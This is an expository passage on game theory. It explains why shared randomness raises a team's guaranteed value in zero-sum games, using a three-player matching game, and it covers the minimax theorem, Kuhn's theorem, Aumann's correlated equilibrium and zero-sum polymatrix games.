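# Shared randomness in zero-sum games: when coordination changes the value

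## One small game with and without a shared coin

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other side loses. A side can consist of several players who share a payoff but have to act separately, such as two partners at a card table, or a sender and a receiver whose radio link somebody is trying to jam. These players form the team, and the opponent is the player whose payoff is the negative of theirs.

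A lone player can be unpredictable by tossing a coin, but being unpredictable is harder for a team. If two teammates each toss their own coin, the opponent cannot predict either of them, but they cannot predict each other either. If both see a single toss that the opponent does not see, they can surprise the opponent and still act together. *Shared randomness* is a random outcome that every member of the team sees and the opponent does not. It raises the payoff the team can guarantee in some games but not in others. The smallest game in which it matters has three players and two words.

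### What a player can guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player picks an action without seeing the other's choice, and a table gives the amount one then pays the other. A player who settles on one action plays a pure strategy, and a player who picks among actions with chosen probabilities plays a mixed strategy. The textbook *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) begins with an example called Pick-a-Hand. A Hider puts either one gold coin in his left hand or two in his right. A Chooser then picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it.

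A Chooser who always picks the left hand can end up with nothing, because the Hider may have used the right, and always picking the right has the same problem. Suppose instead that she picks left with probability 2/3. If the single coin is on the left, she expects 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 of a coin. If the two coins are on the right, she expects 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. She therefore has a guaranteed payoff of 2/3, meaning that her expected payoff is at least that much whatever the Hider does. Checking the Hider's pure strategies is enough to establish this, because if he randomises, her expected payoff is an average of her payoffs against those strategies, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest term.

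This definition assumes that the opponent knows the strategy, including its probabilities, but not how the coin or die will fall. Karlin and Peres describe the value of a game as an amount a player can secure "even if each player's strategy is known to the other". The payoff a strategy guarantees against everything an opponent could do is the same as its payoff against an opponent who knows the strategy and picks his best reply. A real opponent will often know less, and the team then gets at least its guarantee and perhaps more.

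### Three players, two words

*Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) describes a game in which Ada and Bertrand play as a team against an opponent called the Devil. All three say "Heads" or "Tails" at the same moment. The team wins if all three words are the same, and otherwise the Devil wins. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so the team's expected payoff is its probability of winning. Ada and Bertrand may agree on a strategy beforehand, but once play begins, neither sees the other's private random choices.

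If they simply agree to say Heads, the opponent, who knows this, says Tails, and they always lose. They have to randomise. Let Ada toss a private coin that makes her say Heads with probability p, and let Bertrand toss another that makes him say Heads with probability q. Against an opponent who says Heads they win with probability pq, and against one who says Tails they win with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). He will choose whichever is worse for them, so their guarantee is

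min(pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)).

With fair coins, both numbers are 1/4. Leaning towards Heads does not help. At p = q = 0.6, the numbers are 0.36 and 0.16, and the opponent says Tails. No other choice of p and q beats 1/4 either. The product of the two numbers is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Neither factor can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16, and the two numbers cannot both be larger than 1/4.

Now suppose Ada and Bertrand see the same fair coin, hidden from the opponent, and both say what it shows. Their words always agree, and the opponent's word agrees with theirs half the time, whichever he picks, so the team wins with probability 1/2.

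They cannot do better than that, because the opponent can toss a fair coin of his own. The team then wins with half the probability that both say Heads plus half the probability that both say Tails. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the team wins with probability at most 1/2.

The whole difference lies in how often each pair of words comes up:

| | Both Heads | Ada Heads, Bertrand Tails | Ada Tails, Bertrand Heads | Both Tails | Guarantee |
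|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two private fair coins | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One shared fair coin | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ada and Bertrand each say Heads half the time in both rows. With private coins, though, their words differ in half of all rounds, and they lose those rounds whatever the opponent does.

Each row is an example of a *joint strategy*, which is any probability distribution over the team's combined actions. The upper row is also a *product strategy*, in which the members' actions are independent. Private randomness, a random outcome that only one member sees and that is independent of everyone else's, allows only product strategies. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) studies a team whose members can randomise privately as much as they like but have no explicit shared source. A team's *independent value* is the most it can guarantee with product strategies,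 here 1/4. Its *coordinated value* is the most it can guarantee with joint strategies, here 1/2. The gain from shared randomness is the coordinated value minus the independent value, here 1/4.

Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, describe the same game from the opponent's side. The opponent loses 1 whenever all three players match. He can hold his expected loss to 1/4 if the other two randomise separately and to 1/2 if they correlate, so the paper gives the values as −1/4 and −1/2. Bavly and Peretz also measure the mutual information between the two teammates' actions, which is how much one person's action reveals about the other's. It is 0 bits for the private coins and 1 bit for the shared coin.

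Larger teams suffer more from tossing separately. With three members, Brice and colleagues report a guarantee of 1/8 for private coins and 1/2 for a coin that all three see. The argument with products carries over: n members with private coins can guarantee 1/2 to the power n, while a coin they all share still gives 1/2. (If only some members share a coin, or if each pair has its own, the values lie in between and are much harder to find.)

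So far the opponent has replied to the team's strategy. If he instead commits first, he announces the probability with which he will say Heads, but not the word itself, and Ada and Bertrand then choose. If he announces 70 percent, they both say Heads and win 70 percent of the time. His best announcement is 50 percent, and then they both say Heads and win half the time. The team tosses no coins in either case. Brice and colleagues use this to show that the order of commitment matters once a team has two separate members: the team gets 1/4 if it must fix its private coins first, and 1/2 if the opponent must go first. The coordinated value is also 1/2, because it equals the value when the opponent goes first in every finite game of this kind.

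### Why separate coins fall short

A graph can show the loss from using private coins. Each strategy is a point whose first coordinate is the probability that both teammates say Heads and whose second is the probability that both say Tails. These are the team's chances of winning if the opponent says Heads or Tails, respectively, and the team's guarantee is the smaller of the two.

Joint strategies reach every point whose coordinates add up to at most 1. These points form a triangle with a straight edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1) through (1/2, 1/2). Product strategies reach only the points where the *square roots* of the coordinates add up to at most 1. The boundary of this smaller region has the same two ends but curves towards the origin between them, crossing the diagonal at (1/4, 1/4).

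A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The triangle is convex, but the sagging region is not. It contains (1, 0), where both always say Heads, and (0, 1), where both always say Tails, but not the point midway between them. Karlin and Peres's proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem, the central theorem on two-player zero-sum games, relies on a fact about convex sets, and a single player's mixed strategies always form a convex set.

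The plane leaves out the two kinds of mismatch. For the full picture one needs three dimensions, and statisticians drew it long ago for a different purpose, the study of tables that cross two yes-or-no variables. Slavković and Fienberg (2010), in *Algebraic geometry of 2 × 2 contingency tables*, place all joint distributions of two such variables inside a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. In the matching game each corner stands for one pair of words spoken with certainty, and every joint strategy is a point somewhere inside or on the surface. The product strategies are the points that satisfy

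P(both Heads) × P(both Tails) = P(Heads, Tails) × P(Tails, Heads).

These points form a curved sheet, a hyperbolic paraboloid, as Fienberg and Gilbert showed in 1970. The sheet passes through all four corners of the tetrahedron and its centre, where all four probabilities are 1/4. The centre represents the strategy with private fair coins. The strategy with the shared coin is the midpoint of the edge joining "both Heads" to "both Tails", and it is not on the sheet because the sheet meets that edge only at its two ends.

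It is easy to work out how mixing takes a team off the sheet. Suppose that with probability w Ada and Bertrand use private coins with chances p and q of Heads, and otherwise coins with chances p′ and q′. In the resulting mixture, the left side of the equation above exceeds the right side by

w(1 − w)(p − p′)(q − q′).

This is zero only if w is 0 or 1, or if one of the two teammates uses the same coin in both strategies. In every other case, a mixture of two product strategies is not a product. The only straight lines along the sheet are therefore those on which one teammate's probabilities stay fixed while the other's vary. To play a mixture that is not a product, Ada and Bertrand must both know which of the two strategies is in force, so they need a shared random outcome.

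Along the line from the centre of the tetrahedron to the midpoint of the edge, the guarantee rises steadily from 1/4 to 1/2. Halfway along, each matching pair has probability 3/8 and each mismatch 1/8, so the team guarantees 3/8. The team already has half of the gain there, although the mutual information between the two words is only about 0.19 bits. Even a fairly weak dependence between teammates can therefore raise the team's guarantee. The mutual information is not the number of shared coin tosses the team needs, which is a separate and harder question.

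### Coins that do not help

Shared randomness helps the team only if the opponent cannot see it. Brice and colleagues prove in a footnote that public randomness, which the opponent also sees before he acts, does not help the team. They use this result to justify giving the opponent no random source in their model.

Suppose the team's strategy prescribes some behaviour for each public outcome s, and let V(s) be the payoff that this behaviour guarantees. The opponent sees s and knows the strategy, so it can hold the team to V(s) every time, and the team gets the average of V(s) over all outcomes. For at least one outcome s*, V(s*) is at least as large as this average. The team can therefore ignore the public source and always behave as if s* had come up, and its guarantee will be no worse.

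In the matching game, if Ada and Bertrand both say what a public coin shows, the opponent says the reverse and they never win. They do better to ignore it and use their private coins, which guarantee 1/4. When they follow the public coin, they both say Heads half the time and both say Tails half the time, just as with the hidden coin. The frequencies of the team's actions therefore do not determine what the team can guarantee, which also depends on what the opponent saw before he chose.

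A similar argument shows that no kind of randomness helps the team when the opponent's behaviour is fixed and the team knows it. Each pair of words then has a definite expected payoff, and any strategy, whether it uses private coins or a shared one, earns a weighted average of those payoffs. The team can do at least as well by always choosing the best pair. Against an opponent who says Heads 70 percent of the time, "both Heads" wins with probability 0.7, while a shared fair coin wins with probability 0.5 and two private fair coins with probability 0.25. The same holds in more elaborate games, where members see different things or move several times. Each possible outcome of the coins gives a deterministic plan, and at least one of these plans must do as well as their average.

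Philosophers know this as an argument against randomising at all. Icard (2021), in *Why Be Random?*, notes that Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent maximises expected payoff given its beliefs, justifies a random choice essentially only as a way to break ties. The article's 2019 draft quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin". Aumann's remark is fair against a fixed opponent, but not against one who chooses his reply after learning the strategy. If Ada and Bertrand replace their coin with a definite word, he changes his word too.

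The averaging argument stops working when the opponent cannot see the coin. If he can see it, he picks the reply that is worst for the team for each outcome, so the team gets the *average of the worst cases*. If he cannot, he must pick one reply for all outcomes, so the team gets the *worst case of the average*, which is never smaller. For Ada and Bertrand's coin, the average of the worst cases is 0 and the worst case of the average is 1/2.

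### A plan, a coin and a message

"Coordination" can mean that a team agreed on a plan, has a common random signal, or talks during play. These have quite different effects in the matching game.

Any team in this theory can agree on a plan beforehand, and the opponent knows the plan. If the rules were changed so that the team won when *at least one* member said the opponent's word, Ada and Bertrand could agree that she would say Heads and he would say Tails. They would always win, even though the opponent knew their plan, so shared randomness would not help them. In the original game, a plan without randomness is worth 0.

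Ada and Bertrand can get 1/2 by meeting the day before, tossing a coin, and secretly agreeing to say whatever it showed. The secret they share is a random outcome. Their plan is to toss a coin at the meeting and both say what it showed, and the opponent may know that plan. They could toss the coin at any time before the game, even a year in advance, and write the result in two sealed envelopes. They can safely use the result only once, because after the first round the opponent has heard their words.

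*Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021), a paper on two-team games that unfold over time, makes the same distinction between a source that a whole team can observe and independent private sources. In Brice and colleagues' model, the shared source is a number drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. The team can use it to carry out any joint strategy by cutting the interval into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities it wants and assigning one combination of actions to each piece. A trusted mediator could serve the same purpose by drawing a pair of words and privately telling each teammate only the word to say. This resembles Aumann's correlated equilibrium, whose origins Forges and Ray (2024) trace in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, except that Aumann's mediator may send private messages to every player,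 while here the opponent receives none.

Teammates can create a shared coin by communicating during play. If Ada tosses her private coin and secretly tells Bertrand the result before anyone speaks, they win half the time. *Communication Requirements for Generating Correlated Random Variables* (2008) studies a repeated game in which two teammates have a secure channel of limited capacity for this purpose, and relates the capacity to the average payoff they can reach. If the opponent overhears Ada in time, any randomness still hidden from him is known to only one teammate, so their choices are again independent and the team cannot guarantee more than 1/4.

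A message can also give a player information about the opponent's move, which a shared coin cannot. Suppose the opponent speaks first, and only Ada hears him. She can always match his word, so the team wins exactly when Bertrand matches it too. Without a message, Bertrand can guarantee at most a 1/2 chance of winning, by saying Heads or Tails with equal probability. A coin shared with Ada doesn't improve this, because it is independent of the opponent's word. If Ada can send Bertrand one word before he speaks, the team wins every time.

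## 1928 to 1990: Why two opposed players gain nothing from a shared signal

Ada and Bertrand gain from a shared coin because they are a team of two. A lone player facing a lone opponent gains nothing from random signals, even if a mediator privately sends each player a different one, as long as both know the odds behind the signals and act in their own interest. The reasons go back to a theorem from 1928.

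### The minimax theorem and the shape it needs

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a *value*. This is a number v such that the first player has a mixed strategy that earns her at least v on average whatever the second player does, and the second player has a mixed strategy that holds her to at most v. If x and y are the two players' mixed strategies and u(x, y) is the first player's expected payoff, then

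max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = v.

On the left, the first player commits to her strategy and the second replies to it. On the right, he commits and she replies. The theorem means that the order makes no difference. Two strategies that secure v, one for each player, form a *saddle point*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Aumann and Dreze, in *When All is Said and Done, How Should You Play*, date the birth of modern game theory to the theorem. They add that seventy-seven years later, strategic game theory had not advanced beyond it on the two basic questions of how to play and what to expect.

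The proof needs a convex set of strategies, and the graph of the matching game shows where. Plot each of a player's strategies by its payoff against Heads and its payoff against Tails, and let v be her best guarantee. No point in her region then lies above v on both axes, so the region does not overlap the quadrant of points that do. If the region is convex, a straight line through (v, v) separates the two, and it has the equation

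w × (payoff against Heads) + (1 − w) × (payoff against Tails) = v

for some w between 0 and 1. Now treat w as a probability. An opponent who says Heads with probability w holds every strategy in the region to at most v, which is the other half of the theorem.

With private coins, Ada and Bertrand's best guarantee is at (1/4, 1/4), but their region also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). No separating line exists, because a line through (1/4, 1/4) with both of those points on its lower side would need w ≤ 1/4 and 1 − w ≤ 1/4, and these can't both hold since w and 1 − w sum to 1. The opponent therefore has no single strategy that holds the pair to 1/4, so the order of commitment matters. With joint strategies the region is the triangle, and w = 1/2 gives a separating line.

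### What a coalition is worth

Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the theorem to analyze games with three or more players in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). For each coalition, they treated its members as one player and everyone else as a second player, and credited the coalition with the value of that two-player game. Members acting as one player can use any joint strategy. Brandenburger's *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?* (2006) traces the idea of players choosing their strategies jointly to von Neumann's 1928 article and the 1944 book, and distinguishes it from the later idea that players choose separately after seeing related signals.

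The coalition of Ada and Bertrand therefore has its coordinated value of 1/2, not its independent value of 1/4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the shared randomness for granted.

It is easier to see how much rests on this if all three players have payoffs of their own. Moreno and Wooders (1998) study a version with pennies. If all three words match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two and the others lose one each. The coalition values are easy to work out:

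| Coalition | Can secure, in pennies | How |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | −1 | Players 2 and 3 say different words, so the three never match |
| Player 2 alone | −1 | Players 1 and 3 do the same |
| Player 3 alone | 0 | He tosses a fair coin |
| Players 1 and 3 | 1 | One says Heads, the other Tails |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | One says Heads, the other Tails |
| Players 1 and 2 | 0 with a shared coin, −1 with private coins | They say the same random word |

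However the three players split into two sides, the two values add up to zero, by the minimax theorem. They would not if players 1 and 2 played against player 3 with only private coins. The pair could then secure −1 and player 3 could secure 0, so neither side could be sure of the remaining penny. The other two partnerships need only an agreed plan, because a fixed pair of different words secures their value even if everybody knows it.

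Moreno and Wooders were writing about equilibrium concepts in which groups of players, as well as individuals, may change their strategies. These concepts had assumed that players choose independently, but Moreno and Wooders pointed out that this may not be appropriate when the players can communicate. An ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no single player can gain by changing strategy alone, is even less suited to a team. The original matching game has a Nash equilibrium in which everyone tosses a private fair coin and the team wins a quarter of the time. In another, Ada and Bertrand always say Heads, the opponent always says Tails, and the team never wins. Neither teammate can help by switching to Tails alone, although they would always win if both switched.

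### Kuhn's theorem and the player who forgets

One way around this problem is to treat the whole team as a single player. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by having one imaginary coordinator make all of the team's decisions. Any joint change in the members' strategies is then a change in the coordinator's strategy. But Bertrand cannot see what Ada has seen, so the coordinator must forget it before deciding for Bertrand.

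In a game with several moves, a player can use a *mixed strategy*, drawing a complete plan at random before the game begins and following it to the end, or a *behavioural strategy*, randomising afresh at each decision with probabilities that depend on what she knows at that moment. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two methods are equivalent for a player with *perfect recall*, who never forgets anything she has learned or done during the game, but they can differ for a player who forgets.

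Suppose, for instance, that one player must say two words in a row, and that she wants to say Heads twice or Tails twice with equal probability. She could draw one of these two plans beforehand. But she could also toss a coin for the first word and then repeat whatever she said. For the general case, call a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart an *information set*. To turn a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, the player looks at each information set I and chooses action a there with probability

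(probability of drawing a plan that allows I to be reached and chooses a there) ÷ (probability of drawing a plan that allows I to be reached).

This works because a player with perfect recall has the same record of her own earlier observations and actions at every position in I, so the plans that lead to one position in I also lead to every other.

Suppose she forgets her first word before she says the second. She then faces the same information set whichever word she said, and the formula gives Heads probability 1/2. Her two words agree only half the time, as Ada's and Bertrand's do with private coins. If she draws her plan beforehand and can still consult it, her words always agree, as a team's do with a shared coin.

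Carminati and colleagues set out the translation in full:

| Team | One player who forgets |
|---|---|
| A plan for every member | A pure strategy |
| Private randomness only | Behavioural strategies |
| Shared randomness | Mixed strategies |
| Independent value | The most that behavioural strategies guarantee |
| Coordinated value | The value in mixed strategies |

The translation also works in reverse. Any two-player zero-sum game in which the players forget things becomes a game between two teams if we assign each of a player's information sets to a separate teammate and divide that player's payoff equally among the teammates. Merging each team into a coordinator gives back the original game.

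Kuhn also showed that the equivalence needs perfect recall. A forgetful player who picks a plan at random before the game can still do anything she could do by flipping fresh coins at each move, but fresh coins can't always reproduce a random choice of plan. This assumes that she knows how many moves have passed; Carminati and colleagues set aside the case of a player who cannot tell whether she has already made a decision. For forgetful players the set of behavioural strategies need not be convex, so the minimax theorem no longer applies to it. A bridge partnership, treated as a single player, is a familiar example, since neither partner sees the other's cards. Computing the best play for such partnerships has proved hard.

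Carminati and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small signalling game. Nature picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and shows the bit only to player 1, who then announces a bit to everyone. Player 1's teammate, player 2, and their opponent each guess Nature's bit. The team scores 1 if player 2 is right and the opponent is wrong, and −1 otherwise. The independent value is −1/2 and the coordinated value is 0.

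The team wins with probability at most 1/4 without a hidden shared coin and 1/2 with one, which are the matching game's values on a different scale. Suppose that, after the announcement, Nature's bit is 1 with probability r and player 2 guesses 1 with probability a. The team wins with probability ra if the opponent guesses 0, and with probability (1 − r)(1 − a) if he guesses 1. As with Ada's and Bertrand's private coins, the smaller of these cannot exceed 1/4. A more informative announcement helps the opponent as much as it helps player 2. Now suppose the teammates toss a coin before the game and hide the result from the opponent. On heads, player 1 announces the true bit and player 2 believes it. On tails, player 1 announces the opposite and player 2 reverses it. Player 2 is then always right, while the opponent learns nothing and is wrong half the time.

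### Aumann's correlated strategies

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave joint strategies to coalitions. Robert Aumann's 1974 article, which introduced what is now called correlated equilibrium, allowed all the players of any game to base their actions on random events outside the game, and each player might observe different events. In his vocabulary, as Forges and Ray explain it, an event is *secret* to a player if that player observes it and it is independent of everything the others know, and it is *objective* if all players give it the same probability. Aumann showed that if players use only private randomness, meaning events that are both secret and objective, they get the ordinary Nash equilibria. Any other equilibria must come from events that several players observe, or from disagreement about the odds.

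Kôno (2009), in *Noncooperative Game in Cooperation*, reprints several of Aumann's examples. The closest to Ada and Bertrand's situation has three players. Players 1 and 2 each choose A or B, and player 3 chooses left, middle or right. Each cell gives the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order:

| Players 1 and 2 choose | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0, 0, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
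| A and B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B and A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| B and B | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 3 |

Players 1 and 2 toss a fair coin that player 3 cannot see. They both choose A on heads and B on tails, while player 3 always plays middle, and everyone gets 2. Player 3 has no reason to switch, because left would give 3 only on heads and right would give 3 only on tails, so either would average 3/2. Players 1 and 2 have no reason to deviate, since they get nothing if their choices do not match.

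If player 3 saw the coin, he would play left on heads and right on tails, and the arrangement would break down. It would also break down if players 1 and 2 announced a fixed choice. If they used private fair coins while player 3 still played middle, that would be a Nash equilibrium too, but they would match only half the time, and each of the three would have an expected payoff of 1 instead of 2. As in the matching game, two players have to share the coin and hide it from the third, even though player 3 is not their opponent here. He does better not knowing the result, because knowing it would tempt him to switch, which would leave all three worse off.

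Aumann's best-known example has two players and is a version of the game of chicken:

| | Second player yields | Second player insists |
|---|---|---|
| First player yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First player insists | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium where both randomise, each yields with probability 2/3 and expects 14/3, or about 4.67. Suppose instead that a mediator draws one of the three cells other than (0, 0), each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player only what to do. A player told to insist knows the other was told to yield, so insisting pays 7 and yielding pays 6. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist. Yielding then pays 4 on average and insisting 3.5, so obeying is best. Each player expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

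If both players saw the same coin flip, they would then have to play one of the ordinary equilibria. Any average of these equilibria gives the two players a combined payoff of at most 28/3, while the mediator's scheme gives them 10. The scheme requires that each player know only part of what the mediator knows.

In chicken, a player could still hope for the lopsided equilibrium that pays 7. Aumann removed this possibility in another example by adding a third action for each player. Whoever would have received 2 now gains by doing something else, so neither lopsided outcome is an equilibrium. Forges and Ray list the payoffs of the three Nash equilibria that remain, the best of which gives each player 14/3. The mediator's scheme still works and still gives each player 5, more than either gets in any Nash equilibrium.

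### Why signals are worth nothing between two opponents

A shared signal can help in Chicken because both players want to avoid the (0, 0) cell. A two-player zero-sum game has no such outcome. As Forges and Ray note, Aumann already made clear that correlation cannot improve on Nash equilibrium in these games, and the proof takes a few lines.

In any correlated equilibrium, the first player could ignore her recommendations and play an optimal strategy, which by the minimax theorem would earn her at least the value v, however the second player's actions are distributed. Obeying must earn her at least as much, or she would deviate. By the same argument, obeying earns the second player at least −v. Their payoffs add up to zero, so the first player also earns at most v, and every correlated equilibrium gives her exactly v.

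The proof uses only each player's option to ignore the mediator altogether, not the option to disobey a particular recommendation. It therefore also covers *coarse* correlated equilibrium, in which each player decides whether to follow the mediator before hearing anything.

The argument does not carry over to the matching game, because neither Ada nor Bertrand can play an optimal team strategy alone. If Ada ignores a signal, she cannot guarantee the team anything by herself. The team's payoff can therefore differ widely between correlated equilibria of the three-player game. It is 1/2 when Ada and Bertrand share a coin and the opponent tosses his own, 1/4 when all three toss private coins, and 0 when the pair always say Heads and the opponent always says Tails. Mixtures of these equilibria give every payoff in between. No correlated equilibrium gives the team more than the coordinated value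 of 1/2, because the opponent can always hold the team to that value.

The proof also requires both players to use the same probabilities. Aumann's framework allows for players who don't, and he gives horse races and elections as examples of random events whose odds people may disagree on. In a *subjective* correlated equilibrium, each player works out the best reply using their own probabilities. Suppose two people each say Heads or Tails, playing for a penny. The first player wins it if their words match, and the second if they differ, so the value is 0. A stranger whispers one of the two words to each player. The first player believes the whispered words match two times in three, and the second believes they differ two times in three. Both think Heads and Tails are equally common.

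Each player is now willing to say the word they heard. The first expects to match and the second expects to differ, so each expects to win 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a penny. Both expect more than the game's value of 0, even though one player's gain is always the other's loss. The two lower bounds in the proof still hold, but the players calculate their expectations with different odds, so the two expectations no longer have to add up to zero. In effect, the players have made a bet with each other, and at least one of them is wrong about the stranger. If they disagreed instead about a horse race that both could watch, neither would expect to gain from it, because after the race they would play the ordinary game and expect 0.

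*Correlated optimin* (Seven, 2026) reaches the same result in a different way. It starts with any distribution of recommendations, including those players would not want to obey. A player's guarantee is their lowest expected payoff if the others may disobey any recommendation whenever doing so raises their own payoff. A correlated optimin is a distribution whose guarantees cannot rise for one player without falling for another.

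In a two-player zero-sum game, the second player hears the mediator's recommendation to him and then does whatever is worst for the first player given what he has learned about her play. This information can hurt her but never help her. Her guarantee is the average, over his recommendations, of her worst-case payoffs. As with the public coin in the matching game, this average is at most the worst-case payoff of her average behaviour, which is a mixed strategy and so cannot guarantee more than v. By the same argument, no distribution of recommendations can guarantee the second player more than −v. Seven proves that the distributions reaching both limits are exactly the correlated equilibria.

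The two concepts can differ in other games. Seven gives a two-by-two game whose only correlated equilibrium pays the players 1/2 and 2/3, while a correlated optimin pays 8/15 and 7/10, which is better for both. However, the second player could raise her payoff to 14/15 by disobeying one of her recommendations. This would not lower the first player's payoff, but a mediator could not count on the second player to follow the recommendations.

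### What signals can still change

Since the payoff is fixed, signals can change only how often each pair of actions is played. *Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (Forges, 1990), a one-page note in *Econometrica*, discusses these equilibria. The equilibrium distributions have a simple description, which follows from the proof above.

Suppose a correlated equilibrium sometimes recommends action a to the first player. Her belief about the second player's action is then a mixed strategy of his. She has a reply to any such strategy that earns at least v, so obeying earns her at least v after every recommendation. Her average is exactly v, so she must earn exactly v each time. Since obeying is her best reply, the mixed strategy she believes she faces holds her to v and is therefore optimal for him. The same holds with the players exchanged. Conversely, a distribution is a correlated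 equilibrium if each player's belief after every recommendation is an optimal strategy of the other.

If each player has only one optimal strategy, a recommendation gives neither player any information about the other's play, and the only correlated equilibrium is the pair of independent optimal strategies. This is true of the two-player penny game. A signal can correlate the players' choices only if both have several optimal strategies. Suppose they can say their word loudly or softly, and the volume has no effect on who wins. A mediator can then make both of them loud or both of them soft, but cannot make their words depend on each other.

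In *Geometry, Correlated Equilibria and Zero-Sum Games*, Viossat (2003) calls a game prebinding if, after any recommendation, each player is indifferent among all the actions they use in some correlated equilibrium. Every two-player zero-sum game has this property. Viossat proves that a game is prebinding exactly when it has only one correlated equilibrium distribution or has a Nash equilibrium in the relative interior of the set of these distributions. In two-player prebinding games, every correlated equilibrium payoff is also a Nash payoff, even if the players' interests are not strictly opposed.

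*Structure of extreme correlated equilibria* (2011) shows that the corners of the set of correlated equilibria can still have a complicated structure, even in an extension of the penny game in which the players' mixed strategies count as their actions. The extra distributions matter for describing the set, but neither player gains anything from them.

### Games with zero-sum incentives

In some games that are not zero-sum, a shared signal still doesn't help the players. Suppose that in the two-player penny game an outsider pays the first player three pennies whenever the second says Heads. The payoffs no longer add up to zero, but the first player cannot influence the bonus and the second does not receive it, so neither has any reason to play differently. The only correlated equilibrium is still for each player to flip a private fair coin, and no mediator can improve on it.

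Moulin and Vial's *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978) showed that correlation cannot improve on any *completely mixed* Nash equilibrium, one in which every action has positive probability, exactly when a two-player game is strategically zero-sum. Roughly, this means the game becomes zero-sum after rescaling each player's payoffs and adding to them an amount that depends only on the other player's action. Neither change affects the players' best replies. Chicken is not strategically zero-sum, since the mediator raised the payoff from 14/3 in its completely mixed equilibrium to 5.

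Their result covers Aumann's signals and a wider range of schemes, including coarse ones, in which players sign up before hearing their recommendations. The extension matters because signing up early can help where Aumann's signals cannot. Forges and Ray repeat Moulin and Vial's example, a game with three actions each whose only correlated equilibrium pays both players 3. A device picks one of three outcomes, which pay (3, 3), (7, 2) and (2, 7), with equal probability, and acts for anyone who has signed up. A player who signs up expects 4, while one who refuses when the other signs up can get at most 8/3. The scheme would fail if players could back out after hearing their recommendations, because they would do so.

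### When a third player randomises

A shared signal, then, helps two players only if their interests overlap in the right way, but with three players it can normally improve something. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) shows this with a counting argument. Suppose n players have two actions each. A distribution over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium if its probabilities add up to 1 and it satisfies 2n inequalities, called obedience conditions, one for each action of each player. These distributions form a solid with flat faces, and each corner gives positive probability to at most 2n + 1 combinations. If all n players randomise independently, all 2ⁿ combinations occur. With two players that is 4 combinations, within the limit of 5, so their equilibrium can be a corner. With three it is 8, above the limit of 7, so it cannot be.

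A point that is not a corner is a mixture of two other correlated equilibria. For any weighted sum of probabilities we want to maximise, at least one of the two does as well as the mixture, and usually better. Rudov and colleagues prove that in almost all games, with any number of actions, a Nash equilibrium is a corner exactly when at most two players randomise. Matching with three private fair coins fits this result: all three players randomise, and the equilibrium is not a corner. It uses all 8 combinations, and Ada and Bertrand double their chance of winning in the equilibrium where they share a coin.

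The theorem is about whether *some* improvement exists for nearly any goal. It does not imply that every team of two gains against an opponent, because team games with many equal payoffs are not typical, and because the theorem compares equilibria, not what the team can guarantee. Also, in large families of games with many players, signals change how often actions are played but not the payoffs.

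The best known class is *polymatrix* games, which are sums of two-player games. Each player chooses one action, uses it against several others at once, and adds up the payoffs. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, the payoffs of all the players together always add up to zero, although both players in a single pair may gain from their encounter. Cai, Candogan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2016) proved in *Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* that players in these games gain nothing from correlation, even of the coarse kind.

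The proof adds up payoffs in much the same way as the two-player proof. Take a correlated equilibrium and write x₁, x₂ and so on for the frequencies with which each player uses each action. Suppose one player ignores her recommendations and always plays the same action. Her payoff is a sum over separate encounters, so it depends on how often each of the others plays each action, not on whether their actions are correlated. Because she can't gain by deviating from a correlated equilibrium, obeying earns her at least as much as her best fixed action would if everyone else randomised independently with these frequencies. That is at least what she would earn by randomising independently with her own frequencies too. Summed over all players, the payoffs from obeying and from independent play are both zero, so none of these inequalities can be strict. Independent play with the same frequencies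 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it pays everyone exactly what the mediator's scheme paid.

But these games do not have a unique value for each player. Suppose player 1 decides whether player 2 pays player 3 a penny or receives one from player 3, and player 1 gets nothing either way. Every choice by player 1 is an equilibrium, so player 2 may gain or lose a penny. Signals can produce only Nash equilibrium payoffs and averages of them, but there may be many of those.

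The matching game is not polymatrix, because the opponent's loss depends on what Ada and Bertrand do together. It becomes polymatrix if the opponent instead pays the team 1 for each member whose word matches his, whatever the other member says. With private fair coins, the team averages 1/2 from each member, or 1 in total, and the opponent can keep the team from averaging more by tossing a fair coin himself. With a shared coin, the team receives either 0 or 2 in every round and still averages 1.

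## 1960 to 1997: Sender and receiver against a jammer, and how few shared bits are enough

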